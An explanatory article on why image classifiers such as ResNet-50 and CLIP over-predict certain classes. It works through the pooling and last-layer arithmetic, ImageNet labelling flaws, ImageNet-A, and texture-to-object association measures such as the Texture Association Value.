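# Texture-Driven Neuron Responses and Class Over-Prediction in Image Classifiers

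## How a classifier turns neuron activity into a class name

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns one name from a fixed list, such as "tabby cat" or "volleyball". Most classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from large collections of labelled photographs. Some of their mistakes follow a pattern. For example, a classifier may return "volleyball" for a picture of a dog in front of a wire fence, with no ball or net in it, because wire mesh looks much like the nets that often appear in volleyball photographs. One explanation is that some of the network's neurons, the units that make up its layers, respond to a texture or background pattern that resembles part of an object, and their response raises the score of that object's class. If this happens often enough, the classifier over-predicts the class, meaning it assigns the class to more images than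 belong to it.

The dog and the fence are an illustration, but research has documented similar neuron responses and class assignments. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) describes a neuron that seems to respond to some grid-like textures as it does to nets, though this alone does not show that the network chose a wrong class name. *Explorations in Texture Learning* (Hoak and McDaniel, 2024) reports the classes that ResNet-50, a widely used network, assigned to photographs of textures. The network classified 19.9% of the "grid" pictures as "window screen" and 14.8% of the "meshed" pictures as "chainlink fence". Some of those pictures may well show a real screen or a real fence, so the percentages are not pure error rates. Whether a neuron's response can produce a wrong class name depends on the arithmetic that turns neuron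 activity into a name.

### What the classifier learns from

Most research on these errors uses networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of web photographs. The commonly used version, described in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), has 1,000 classes and about 1.28 million training images, with between 732 and 1,300 per class. Researchers normally measure accuracy on a separate validation set of 50 images per class, because the labels of the official test set are not public. Each validation image therefore accounts for two percentage points of its class's accuracy.

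Each image has exactly one label. The people who checked the labels confirmed that the picture contained the named object, but nobody asked them what else was in it. During training, the label therefore applies to the whole photograph, including the net and gymnasium. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) suggests that frequent background elements can become associated with a class as a result, and gives wood and nails as an example. This is an informed observation from looking through tens of thousands of difficult images, and the paper did not measure the effect.

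### From pixels to pooled activations

A convolutional network processes an image in layers. Each layer slides small filters, which are blocks of learned numbers, over the previous layer's output, or over the pixels in the first layer. At every position, the network multiplies the filter's numbers by the values underneath, adds up the products and, in the usual design, sets negative results to zero. The results for one filter form a map over the image, and the filter and its map together make up a channel. In a convolutional layer, "neuron" means one channel. The number at each position in the map is the neuron's activation there. It is high where the image contains the pattern the neuron responds to and low or zero elsewhere.

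An activation's receptive field is the part of the image that can affect it. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced the ResNet family of networks. In a ResNet's first layer, the receptive field is 7 × 7 pixels, large enough for little more than an edge or a patch of colour. Later layers combine neighbouring positions of the layers below, so receptive fields grow with depth. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) summarises the usual finding that neurons respond to patterns such as textures in early layers and to things like dog heads and bicycle wheels in late ones. The maps also shrink with depth, so an image of 224 × 224 pixels reaches the end of a ResNet as a stack of 7 × 7 maps, 512 of them in ResNet-18 and 2,048 in ResNet-50.

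A vision transformer, the main alternative design, cuts the image into patches. Every layer combines information from all the patches through an operation called attention, so receptive fields can span the whole image from the first layer. A neuron in this design is one entry in the list of numbers that represents a patch. A linear layer still computes the class scores at the end.

The last maps of a convolutional network record where each pattern lies, which a class name does not require. Global average pooling discards the location by replacing each map with the average of its values (49 in a ResNet), leaving one number per neuron, the pooled activation. *Network In Network* (2013) proposed this step to replace heavier final layers that tended to overfit, and listed as an advantage that the result changes little when an object shifts within the frame. However, the average combines how strongly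 a neuron responds with how much of the picture it responds to, and nothing later in the network can separate the two.

### From pooled activations to a name

The last layer computes one score for every class:

score(c) = Σₖ w(c,k) · a(k) + b(c)

Here a(k) is the pooled activation of neuron k, w(c,k) is the learned weight between neuron k and class c, and b(c) is the class's bias, a constant. The sum runs over all neurons in the last convolutional layer. ResNet-50 has 2,048 products per class and slightly over two million weights in all. A neuron's activity counts as evidence for the class if the weight is positive and against it if the weight is negative. In *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) sum each neuron's activation map instead of averaging it and leave out the bias, which in their experience hardly affects classification. *CNN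 Attention Guidance for Improved Orthopedics Radiographic Fracture Classification* (2022) uses the form with the average and the bias.

A function known as softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

probability(c) = exp(score(c)) / Σⱼ exp(score(j))

The sum in the denominator runs over all 1,000 classes, so the probabilities add up to one. Softmax keeps the order of the scores, and the classifier returns the class with the highest score. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so if a neuron added the same amount to every class's score, no probability would change.

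*Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (Wong, Santurkar and Mądry, 2021) reports how ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet changes when its last layer uses fewer of the 2,048 neurons. With only the ten neurons with the largest weights, accuracy fell from 74.0% to 58.5%. With those ten removed and the rest kept, it was 55.2%. The evidence for a class is thus spread over many neurons, with a good deal of overlap. A new last layer, fitted to use only 20 to 30 neurons per class, still reached 72.2%. In the standard network, then, one neuron will seldom determine the predicted class by itself, though it can decide between two classes with close scores.

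### Why a weak response can outweigh a strong one

As an example with invented numbers, suppose one neuron in the last convolutional layer responds to mesh, and its weight for "volleyball" is 2. In one photograph, a volleyball net covers 20% of the positions in the map, and the neuron responds at 3.0 there and nowhere else. In another, a fence behind a dog covers 80% of the positions. The fence matches the neuron's pattern less well, so the neuron responds to it at only 1.5.

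| | Volleyball net | Wire fence |
|---|---|---|
| Activation where the pattern lies | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Share of positions | 20% | 80% |
| Pooled activation | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Amount added to the "volleyball" score | 1.2 | 2.4 |

The fence excites the neuron half as strongly as the net but adds twice as much to the score. The two would add equal amounts if the fence covered 40% of the positions, and the fence would add more if it covered a larger share. ImageNet photographs leave plenty of room for a background that large. Russakovsky and colleagues report that the object occupies 35.8% of the image area in the average class.

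Suppose everything else in the dog picture gives the dog's class a score of 5.0 and "volleyball" a score of 3.0. An extra 1.2 would raise "volleyball" to 4.2, and the dog's class would still have the higher score. The fence's 2.4 raises "volleyball" to 5.4, which puts it ahead. If we ignore the other 998 classes, softmax then gives "volleyball" a probability of about 60%.

This simplifies by assuming that the mesh neuron doesn't affect the dog's score. In fact, its pooled activation of 1.2 contributes to all 1,000 scores, with a separate weight for each. ImageNet has a class "chainlink fence", and a mesh neuron may well have a larger weight for that class than for "volleyball". A real volleyball photograph would also tend to activate neurons that respond to balls, arms and players, which the dog picture would not. The error occurs only if the mesh neuron's weight for "volleyball" is high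 compared with its weights for competing classes, and the contributions from other neurons leave the scores close enough for that difference to change which class scores highest.

The result also depends on averaging. If the network instead kept the largest value of each map, the net would add 6.0 and the fence 3.0, whatever area they covered. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues trained the GoogLeNet network both ways and found nearly the same classification error, 35.0% with the average and 35.6% with the maximum. They preferred the average because it encourages the network to respond to the full extent of an object, while the maximum encourages it to respond only to the most distinctive part. A network trained with the maximum would not necessarily make fewer background errors, since it would learn different filters and weights.

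Pooling and the last layer are both linear, so applying the weights at every position and then averaging gives the same score. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues call the values before averaging a class activation map, which is a heat map of the evidence for one class. In the example, the map would show 6.0 at each position of the net and 3.0 at each position of the fence. A reader who judges the map by its brightest spot would therefore rank the net above the fence, although the fence contributed more to the score.

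Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built an extreme version of this principle. Their BagNets compute class evidence separately for small patches of the image, at most 33 × 33 pixels, and then average the evidence across patches. They point out that, for such a network, a picture of five loose wheels contains more evidence for a bicycle than a photograph of an actual bicycle. The BagNet with the largest patches had the correct class among its top five guesses for 87.6% of images, so a classifier can perform well using local patterns and how much of the image they cover.

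The example carries over only partly to ordinary networks, because they have larger receptive fields. A late neuron's activation at one position depends on a wide region around it, so it could in principle respond to mesh only when players stand nearby. The arithmetic assumes that the neuron responds to the fence.

Area seems to matter in ordinary networks too. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to a well-known set of test images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, because the texture covers the background as well as the object. They argue that convolutional networks aggregate local evidence over positions, so this layout strengthens the texture's class regardless of any preference for texture. *Reproduction of Lateral Inhibition-Inspired Convolutional Neural Network for Visual Attention* (2020)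 examines photographs that a network misclassified but got right once the background was blurred. In dozens of them, the background seemed to outweigh the object because it took up so much more of the picture. These cases were identified by eye, so they show that such errors occur but give little evidence of how common they are.

### Texture, shape, colour and background

A texture is a repeated local pattern, such as a grid, knitting or fur, that stays recognisable when its parts are rearranged. A photograph of a fence still looks like wire mesh after it is cut into squares and shuffled, but a dog becomes hard to find. Burgert and colleagues shuffled 800 ImageNet images this way, using a 6 × 6 grid. Their two measures of texture, which track fine local variation, did not change. Their combined measure of shape, which compares edges with those of the original image, fell to 18% of its starting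 value.

Shape is the arrangement of contours. Global shape is the outline of a whole object, and local shape is the form of its parts, such as an ear or a paw. Colour is separate from both, since a fence in a black-and-white photograph is still a fence. Material is also separate, since a grid can be made of steel, thread or ink. Hoak and McDaniel used pictures from a collection that follows these distinctions. *Describing Textures in the Wild* (2013), which introduced the collection, sorts photographs under 47 descriptive words and chooses pictures in which the texture fills the frame.

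The line between texture and local shape is the least clear of these. A diamond of wire is a small shape that becomes a texture when repeated a few hundred times. A net close to the camera may show only four or five large openings, which shuffling would destroy, while the same net seen across a sports hall easily passes the shuffling test. When a neuron responds to mesh, it can be hard to tell whether it is excited by the repetition or by the individual crossing of two wires.

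The background is everything in a picture outside the object that the label names. It often contains textures such as grass, brick or mesh, but it can also contain other objects. In *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) estimate that 15% to 21% of the validation images show objects from more than one ImageNet class. In one picture labeled "computer mouse", they counted objects from at least 11 other classes, including a keyboard, a printer and a desk. If a classifier answers "desk" for that picture, the answer counts as wrong even though the picture shows a desk.

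A texture can also be on an object rather than in the background. Brendel and Bethge show a photograph that both a BagNet and an ordinary network misclassified, apparently because a green blanket in it has a texture like guacamole. Removing the background would leave such a texture in place if it covered the labelled object, and would also remove any real desks and keyboards along with the mesh.

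## What it means to over-predict a class

A false positive is an image assigned to a class whose object it does not show, such as a photo of a dog labelled "volleyball". Over-prediction concerns a whole set of images, and even a long list of false positives does not establish it without three counts: how many images belong to the class, how many the classifier assigned to it, and how many of those assignments were correct.

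### Precision, recall and the prediction ratio

precision = correct predictions of the class / all predictions of the class

recall = correct predictions of the class / true members of the class

prediction ratio = all predictions of the class / true members of the class

The ratio equals recall divided by precision. A classifier over-predicts a class when the ratio is above 1. The following example uses invented numbers for two classes with 50 true images each.

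| | "Volleyball" | "Window screen" |
|---|---|---|
| True images | 50 | 50 |
| Predictions | 80 | 50 |
| Correct predictions | 40 | 25 |
| False positives | 40 | 25 |
| Missed images | 10 | 25 |
| Precision | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Recall | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Prediction ratio | 1.6 | 1.0 |

The classifier's "volleyball" and "window screen" answers are each wrong half the time, but it over-predicts only "volleyball". For "window screen", it misses as many images as it wrongly adds. Predictions minus true members always equals false positives minus misses, so the ratio of predictions to true members measures only the balance between these two kinds of error.

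This matters because the texture explanation concerns false positives. A neuron that responds to any kind of mesh could cause all 25 false window screen predictions, and the ratio would still be 1.0. A ratio of 1.6 also does not show where the 40 false volleyball predictions came from.

The classifier gives each image exactly one label, so on a test set with equally sized classes the ratios average 1, and extra predictions for one class mean fewer for others. Small departures from 1 mean little. If a class of 50 images typically has ten misses and ten false positives, and the errors are independent, the number of predictions typically varies by about four from chance alone, so a ratio of 0.9 or 1.1 is unremarkable.

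### Second objects, wrong labels and twin classes

These counts assume that each image belongs to one class and that its label is right. Several groups have relabelled ImageNet's validation images and found both assumptions unreliable.

*From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) asked annotators to name every object in ten validation images per class and pick the main one. Of the 10,000 images, 2,156 showed objects from more than one class. In 650 of those, most annotators chose a main object other than the one on the label. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) had people check the 24,889 images on which a group of models did not unanimously agree with the label. About 29% of these images, or roughly 15% of the full validation set, showed several objects or had a label with synonyms among the other classes.

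Newer counts of multi-label images are higher. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, found more than one valid label on 37.9% of the images in 625 classes. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, found a rate of 33.3% across all 50,000 validation images. They attribute the increase over older counts to how thoroughly their annotators searched each picture. Some of these images show only one object. An agaric automatically gets the label "mushroom" as well, and one woollen cardigan has the labels "cardigan" and "wool". A classifier that answers "wool" for that cardigan is correct, even if it responds only to the knitted texture.

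Naming a valid second object, such as the desk in the "computer mouse" picture, counts as a mistake. Tsipras and colleagues found that accuracy was about ten percentage points lower on images with multiple objects, and that the gap nearly disappeared when naming any object in the picture counted as correct. A class whose objects appear in photographs of many other classes could therefore seem over-predicted even if the classifier named only objects that were there.

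Wrong labels have the same effect. Volkov and colleagues judge about 12% of the original labels incorrect, including those on the 3.8% of images that show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. One picture labelled "pier" shows a suspension bridge. Animal labels are a particular problem. *Bugs in the Data* (2022) reports that many of ImageNet's mislabelled wildlife photographs belong in a different ImageNet class, so a classifier that recognises the species is marked wrong.

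Overall accuracy is a poor guide to how many apparent mistakes disappear after relabelling, because changes in opposite directions mostly cancel out. For EfficientNetV2-XL, a convolutional network, Kisel and colleagues report 85.3% accuracy on the old labels and 86.5% on the new ones, but only 80.1% of the images were right under both sets. About 6.5% went from wrong to right, and 5.2% went from right to wrong. Some of the 6.5% is an artefact, because the study accepts any answer for the 4.3% of images with no valid label. Even if all of those are taken out, at least 2.2% of the images had valid answers that were scored as mistakes. Between 15% and 44% of this network's apparent mistakes were therefore valid answers.

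The 5.2% that went from right to wrong probably reflects training, because ImageNet's training labels come from the same process as its validation labels, and networks learn the biases of that process. Beyer and colleagues calculated that a classifier choosing at random among the valid names would match the label on about 30% of "desktop computer" images, since most of them also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. Two strong networks of the time matched it on 71.1%. Tsipras and colleagues found something similar with "pickelhaube", a spiked helmet. Annotators usually thought the military uniform was the main object, but networks still tended to predict "pickelhaube". They suggest that the networks had learned that uniforms are common in "pickelhaube" pictures. If so, a feature outside the labelled object was raising the score for that class, though here the prediction counts as correct.

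Some pairs of ImageNet classes name the same thing, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", or "laptop" and "notebook". Suppose a classifier assigns all 50 images from each of the two sunglasses classes to "sunglasses". That class then has a recall of 1.0, a precision of 0.5 and a prediction ratio of 2.0, which is a worse ratio than that of the invented "volleyball" class, even though the classifier recognized the object in every image. Tsipras and colleagues found pairs of classes that none of their networks could separate much better than chance.

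A sound test of the texture explanation should therefore count a false positive only when nothing in the picture fits the name the classifier gave or any of its synonyms. The prediction ratio is harder to correct. When images have several valid labels, the classes together have more true members than there are images, and even a flawless classifier that returns one name per image would have an average ratio below 1.

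### Unequal training frequencies

A classifier can also favour a class because it saw more examples of it in training. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) demonstrates this with four classes from CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs. The network trained on 400 images each of cats, dogs and automobiles but only 90 trucks. The test set had 150 images of each. Adding up the published confusion matrix, a table of how many images of each true class received each name, gives these figures:

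| | Training images | Predictions | Precision | Recall | Prediction ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 400 | 137 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.91 |
| Dog | 400 | 181 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 1.21 |
| Automobile | 400 | 264 | 0.51 | 0.89 | 1.76 |
| Truck | 90 | 18 | 0.72 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

The network classified 103 of the 150 trucks as automobiles and only two automobiles as trucks. It confuses the two classes because they look alike, and the shortage of trucks in training plausibly explains why the errors run mostly one way. The example has no matching run with 400 trucks to test this. However, Bennett and Min (2020), in *Causal Explanations of Image Misclassifications*, trained six convolutional networks on the full CIFAR-10, where all classes are the same size, and found that cars and trucks were each mistaken for the other. Class frequency doesn't explain every difference in prediction counts, since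 "dog" had no more training images than "cat" but still received 44 more predictions.

The same pattern appears in a model that takes both video and text. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) tested this model on 45 clips per emotion. The model often classified clips of rare emotions, such as contempt and disappointment, as the common class "neutral", but almost never classified neutral clips as rare emotions. It confused pairs of common emotions with similar meanings about equally in both directions.

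ImageNet's largest training class is less than twice the size of its smallest, so class size should matter much less there than it did for the trucks. But according to *Bugs in the Data*, many ImageNet classes consist of subclasses with very different numbers of images. *Reducing Class Bias In Data-Balanced Datasets Through Hardness-Based Resampling* (2025) trained five ResNet-18 networks on each of two balanced datasets and still found large gaps in recall between classes. These gaps alone do not show over-prediction, because recall does not count false positives.

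### Predictions that pile up on some classes

Bennett and Min offered an early way to rank classes by the errors they receive. For each true class, they calculated what share of its misclassified images went to each wrong class. A class's weighted in-degree is the sum of the shares it receives from all the others. This sum doesn't account for how many images each share represents. Their VGG16 network misclassified 152 of 1,000 cats but only 36 of 1,000 frogs. If half the misclassified cats were labeled "dog" and half the misclassified frogs were labeled "cat", each group would add 0.5 to the receiving class's weighted in-degree, although the first contains 76 images and the second 18.

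Bennett and Min's more useful result is that some pairs of classes are confused about equally in both directions, while others are confused mainly in one. All six networks mistook cats and dogs for each other, and likewise cars and trucks, but they labeled frogs as cats more readily than cats as frogs. Two-way errors leave the prediction ratio near 1, while one-way errors raise it for the class that receives them. Bennett and Min suspected that two-way errors occur because the objects look alike and that irrelevant parts of the picture cause the one-way errors. The evidence for this is thin. The class scores did not differ significantly between the two kinds of error, and the published demonstration of the background's role consists of two ship photographs that VGG16 stopped classifying as planes after parts of the background were blacked out.

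Larger imbalances appeared in CLIP, a network trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. CLIP can classify images without training on labelled examples from the task, which is called zero-shot classification. It compares an image with a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and returns the closest match. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022) ran CLIP on ImageNet's training images in *Debiased Learning from Naturally Imbalanced Pseudo-Labels*. It assigned more than 3,500 images to one class, about three times as many as the class contains. Many of the classes that CLIP predicted most often had low precision, so the extra predictions were largely wrong according to ImageNet's labels. CLIP's predictions were also imbalanced on five other datasets.

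Wang and colleagues mainly blame similarity between classes. They compared the ten classes CLIP predicted most with the ten it predicted least, and found that the least-predicted classes had much closer neighbours in CLIP's internal representation. This helps to explain which classes lose images, but it explains less about the classes that gain them, since those had few close neighbours. The comparison does not show why CLIP assigned the extra images to those classes.

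Ordinary classifiers show a milder version. *On Measuring Excess Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) counted the predictions of 50 networks, half of them trained under extra constraints, on a test set with 100 images per class. The constrained networks clearly over-predicted "chimpanzee": only one of the 25 predicted it fewer than 100 times. The unconstrained networks over-predicted it less strongly, and their counts for most classes stayed close to 100. All the networks were tested on the same images, so a shared surplus could come partly from those particular images.

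In *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026) call a class that receives a disproportionate share of the predictions a "prediction hub". They measure concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every class receives the same number of predictions and approaches 1 when a few classes receive nearly all of them. They study CLIP, which represents images and texts in two separate clusters, after a popular adjustment that shifts the clusters towards each other. A small shift often helped, but a large one was harmful. At the worst setting, predictions for 33,804 images across ten datasets changed from right to wrong, and on average two thirds of a dataset's new errors went to just five classes.

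This adjustment causes over-prediction because its shift adds a nearly fixed bonus to each class's score, whatever the picture shows, and the bonus differs between classes. On all ten datasets, classes with a larger bonus tended to receive more predictions. When Sato and colleagues subtracted the bonus, predictions became less concentrated on every dataset, and most datasets regained part of the lost accuracy. So a classifier can over-predict a class even when no neuron responds to one texture as if it were another. The bias b(c) in an ordinary network's last layer could in principle have the same effect.

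Sato and colleagues also show why predictions need to be compared with true class sizes. One of their datasets, Caltech101, has very unequal classes, and accuracy on it rose as predictions became more concentrated under a different adjustment. When they divided the number of predictions for each class by the class's true size (the prediction ratio defined above), the relationship reversed and matched the other datasets.

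### ImageNet-A

Counts by class don't show what the misclassified pictures have in common. To find out, researchers often use ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 unedited photographs that Hendrycks and colleagues collected because ResNet-50 misclassifies them.

They began with 200 ImageNet classes, chosen so that confusing any two would be an obvious mistake. They left out overlapping classes, such as "bee" and "honeycomb", and classes that often serve as backdrops, such as "valley". They then downloaded photographs from iNaturalist, Flickr and DuckDuckGo, found by their user-supplied tags, and ran two versions of ResNet-50 on ten crops of each. They discarded a photograph if either network classified any crop correctly or gave the right class a probability above 15%. Some confusions, such as Persian cat and lynx, were far more common than others, so they then kept at most 15 examples of each. Finally,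 graduate students who had memorised the classes picked clear photographs that showed only one of them.

This care removes many of the problems described above, but probably not all. Volkov and colleagues estimate that at least 433 of the photographs are mislabeled. Two recent models, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP 2, gave the same answer on 3,541 of the photographs. That answer contradicted the label 14.8% of the time, compared with 2.6% on comparable ImageNet images, and the researchers attribute the difference to bad labels. But ImageNet-A consists of pictures chosen to mislead a classifier, and two models may well make the same mistake on them more often than on ordinary pictures. If so, 433 is too high to be a lower bound.

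Hendrycks and colleagues also listed kinds of mistake they had noticed among the candidates. Classifiers apply some labels too broadly, such as "sundial" for metal, "harvestman" (a long-legged relative of spiders) for thin radiating lines, "tricycle" for bicycles and circles, and "digital clock" for keyboards and calculators. Classifiers also associate surroundings with a class, linking not only wood with nails but also snow with shovels, leafy branches with white-headed capuchin monkeys, hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds, and dumpsters with garbage trucks. Wood and leaves fit the texture explanation well, and snow perhaps does. Feeders and dumpsters are objects, and a neuron that recognised the objects themselves would cause the same error. Telling these possibilities apart requires measuring texture in the ImageNet-A pictures or testing classifiers on backgrounds with the object removed.

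The mistakes also occur in networks other than the one used for filtering. DenseNet-121, a different convolutional network, scored about 2% on ImageNet-A, while ordinary classifiers usually reach 90% or more on normal images of the same classes. Students scored an estimated 90% on ImageNet-A.

The photographs were selected because they were misclassified, so none of these results, including the 2% accuracy, shows how common such errors are in photographs in general. The cap of 15 also reduces the differences between frequent and rare confusions, and a prediction ratio depends on those differences.

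The dragonfly photographs show how much information the selection removes. Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded 81,413 of them, of which 8,925 passed the ResNet-50 filter, 1,452 remained after the cap, and 80 entered the dataset. The 11% that passed the filter is an unreliable estimate of the error rate. The filter removed photographs that a network got wrong on nine crops and right on the tenth, which makes the figure too low, and kept photographs that users had tagged wrongly, which makes it too high. Even a correct figure would measure only how often the networks miss dragonflies. Finding out whether they over-predict "nail" would require counting how often they give that answer on an unfiltered collection, and how many of those pictures contain a nail.

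## Texture images that classifiers name as objects

Each photograph in ImageNet-A combines texture with an object, a setting and colours, so a wrong label has several possible causes. Pictures that show little besides texture rule out most of these causes. A classifier trained on ImageNet has no class for "striped" or "polka-dotted", but it must give every picture one of its 1,000 labels. If it gives the same label to many different striped pictures, it has a texture-object association, a measured tendency to label images of a certain texture as a certain object.

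### ResNet-50's names for 47 textures

To measure such associations, Hoak and McDaniel ran ResNet-50 on all 5,640 photographs of the collection with 47 texture words, the Describable Textures Dataset. For each pair of a texture and an object they computed an effect size, which is the share of the texture's pictures that the network assigned to the object. If the network spread its answers evenly over all classes, every effect size would be 0.1%. These are some of the results:

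| Texture | Most frequent answer | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeycombed | honeycomb (73.1%) | chain mail (7.1%) | velvet (2.7%) |
| Cobwebbed | spider web (65.5%) | poncho (4.6%) | radio telescope (4.6%) |
| Striped | zebra (38.1%) | tiger (16.9%) | velvet (9.3%) |
| Dotted | bib (24.8%) | shower curtain (14.8%) | wallet (9.7%) |
| Meshed | chainlink fence (14.8%) | honeycomb (14.0%) | window screen (13.7%) |
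| Scaly | honeycomb (13.5%) | tile roof (7.1%) | wool (6.1%) |
| Smeared | mask (5.7%) | velvet (5.4%) | jellyfish (4.1%) |

The strongest associations are ones most people would expect, such as honeycombed pictures with the class "honeycomb". Those pictures include both bathroom tiles and real honeycombs, so the network seems to respond to the repeated hexagons and not only to wax or its colour.

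The link between dots and bibs is less obvious. ResNet-50 classified about a quarter of both the dotted and the polka-dotted pictures as "bib". Hoak and McDaniel looked through part of the "bib" class in ImageNet's training set and easily found bibs with polka dots. Dots are therefore probably a spurious feature, since they don't make something a bib. However, Hoak and McDaniel didn't count how many bibs have dots, or how many wallets and shower curtains do.

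They also expected an association between scaly pictures and fish or reptiles, but did not find one. Many of the pictures appear to show the scales of these animals, yet the most frequent answer was "honeycomb", and no fish or reptile reached the top three. They suggest that the training photographs of these animals may have had too little variety, or that the network learned to recognise the animals by shape or colour. The answers may also have been split among ImageNet's dozens of fish and reptile classes. If ten of these classes each received 4% of the scaly pictures, together they would far outnumber "honeycomb" without appearing in the table.

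Only the honeycombed and cobwebbed textures received the same label for more than half of their pictures. For the median texture, the most frequent label covered 15.3% of the pictures. "Volleyball" is not among the top three labels for any of the 47 textures, including "grid" and "meshed", so the dog in front of the wire fence remains a hypothetical case. On this evidence, mesh mainly favours "chainlink fence", "honeycomb" and "window screen".

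The table also shows predictions concentrating on one class, "velvet", which is among the top three answers for 19 of the 47 textures, from "paisley" and "wrinkled" to "stained" and "marbled". If every texture counts equally, those 19 shares add up to between 4% and 5% of all the pictures, over 40 times what the class would get if predictions were spread evenly. Perhaps the network responds to any close-up of a surface without a clear object as it would to a photograph of cloth.

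Some of these labels are correct. According to *In or Out?* (2023), which checked several datasets that researchers use as "not ImageNet" material, 25.6% of the images in the Describable Textures Dataset contain an object from an ImageNet class. The share probably varies widely by texture. A striped image may show a real zebra, and a cobwebbed image is likely to show a real spider web, so the 65.5% effect size for "spider web" may mostly reflect accurate recognition. The dotted images are better evidence that classifiers associate a texture with an object that isn't present, since few of them are likely to show bibs.

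### The Texture Association Value

Effect sizes have another weakness. If a network answered "velvet" for a third of all pictures, "velvet" would have a high effect size with every texture, and none of those numbers would reveal anything particular about the texture. Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024), in *Err on the Side of Texture*, therefore proposed the Texture Association Value, or TAV, which is high only when the texture and the object mostly go with each other. For texture i and object j it is:

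TAV(i,j) = PT(i,j) · (1 − TH(i)) · PO(i,j) · (1 − OH(j))

PT(i,j) is the effect size introduced earlier, the share of texture i's images that the network named j. PO(i,j) is the share of all texture images named j that came from texture i.

TH(i) and OH(j) are entropies, which measure how widely a set of shares is spread. The entropy of shares p is −Σ p log p, which is zero when one option has the whole share and largest when all options have equal shares. TH(i) measures how widely the network's answers for texture i are spread over the objects, and OH(j) measures how widely the pictures it named j are spread over the textures. Subtracting each entropy from one gives a higher value when the spread is narrower.

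As an example with invented numbers, take two textures with 100 pictures each and a classifier that knows only two objects.

| | Object 1 | Object 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Texture A | 80 | 20 |
| Texture B | 10 | 90 |

For texture A and object 1, with logarithms to base 2:

- PT = 80/100 = 0.800
- PO = 80/90 = 0.889
- TH is the entropy of the shares 0.8 and 0.2, which is 0.722, so 1 − TH = 0.278
- OH is the entropy of the shares 0.889 and 0.111, which is 0.503, so 1 − OH = 0.497

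The product is about 0.098. Texture B and object 2 score about 0.124, and the two remaining pairs score about 0.003 each. The measure clearly separates strong pairs from weak ones, but the absolute size of a score means little, since an association that holds for 80% of a texture's pictures scores below 0.1 here.

The concentration factors in the example are never negative because the base-2 entropy of two options cannot exceed 1, but with more options it can. Four equal shares have an entropy of 2, which gives a factor of 1 − 2 = −1. If four textures each spread evenly over four objects, there is no association between texture and object, yet both factors are −1 and their product is positive. Every pair then scores 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625, almost two thirds of the score for texture A and object 1.

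Dividing each entropy by its largest possible value would solve the problem. That value is the logarithm of 1,000 for the objects in the study and of 56 for the textures. *Err on the Side of Texture* gives the logarithm with no base and no divisor. Its bar chart of the strongest pairs shows "normalized" values from 0 to 1, but this may only mean that the final scores were rescaled.

Without normalisation, 1 − TH would be negative for all 47 textures in Hoak and McDaniel's results, because the published shares imply an entropy of at least 1.6 in base 2 even for "honeycombed", the most concentrated texture. A close match between a texture and an object would tend to score below zero, at the bottom of the ranking. The published ranking has sensible pairs at the top, such as braided pictures with "knot" and spiralled ones with "coil", so Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel probably did normalise the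 entropies in some way.

Even with that repair, the TAV is less useful than simple counts of the classifier's answers for finding classes that receive too many texture pictures. By design, when a classifier gives many textures the same object name, the score is low for each of them. Paisley pictures had the largest effect size for "velvet", 22.3%, but they made up at most about 10% of the pictures that ResNet-50 named "velvet". PO and the TAV would therefore be low, even though "velvet" is the clearest example of over-prediction in those results.

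Both measures use only the classifier's final answers, and Hoak and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not examine the network's internal layers. A high score linking grid pictures to "window screen" could come from one neuron that responds to grids, from hundreds of neurons that each contribute a little, or partly from the constant that the last layer adds to that class's score.

### A larger collection of artificial textures

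The Describable Textures Dataset has about 120 pictures per texture, which is few for estimating how often a classifier names each of 1,000 objects. *On Synthetic Texture Datasets* (Hoak and McDaniel, 2024) introduces a much larger collection, the Prompted Textures Dataset. Hoak and McDaniel took the 47 texture words, added nine more, such as "fluffy", "hairy" and "feathered", and combined them with words for style, layout and colour. This gave 96,768 descriptions, such as "photorealistic randomized vivid red polka-dotted texture". They then used Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image program, to generate five pictures for each description.

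The image generator's safety filter, which is meant to block explicit images, at first rejected up to 60% of the pictures. Nearly every description containing "paisley" led to at least one rejection. Hoak and McDaniel found nothing explicit in the rejected pictures, but left them out and generated replacements. The rejected pictures tended to be smoother and more muted than the others, so the collection may contain too few smooth, muted textures.

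Three further filters each removed about a fifth of the remaining pictures. One discarded pictures dominated by coarse structure, which often indicates an object. Another discarded nearly uniform pictures, and the last used CLIP to discard pictures that matched their descriptions poorly. Nine people rated how well 900 pictures represented their descriptions, using a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating was 3.56 before filtering and 3.72 after. Each picture's texture label is the texture word in its description, and these ratings suggest that the picture does not always fit that word well.

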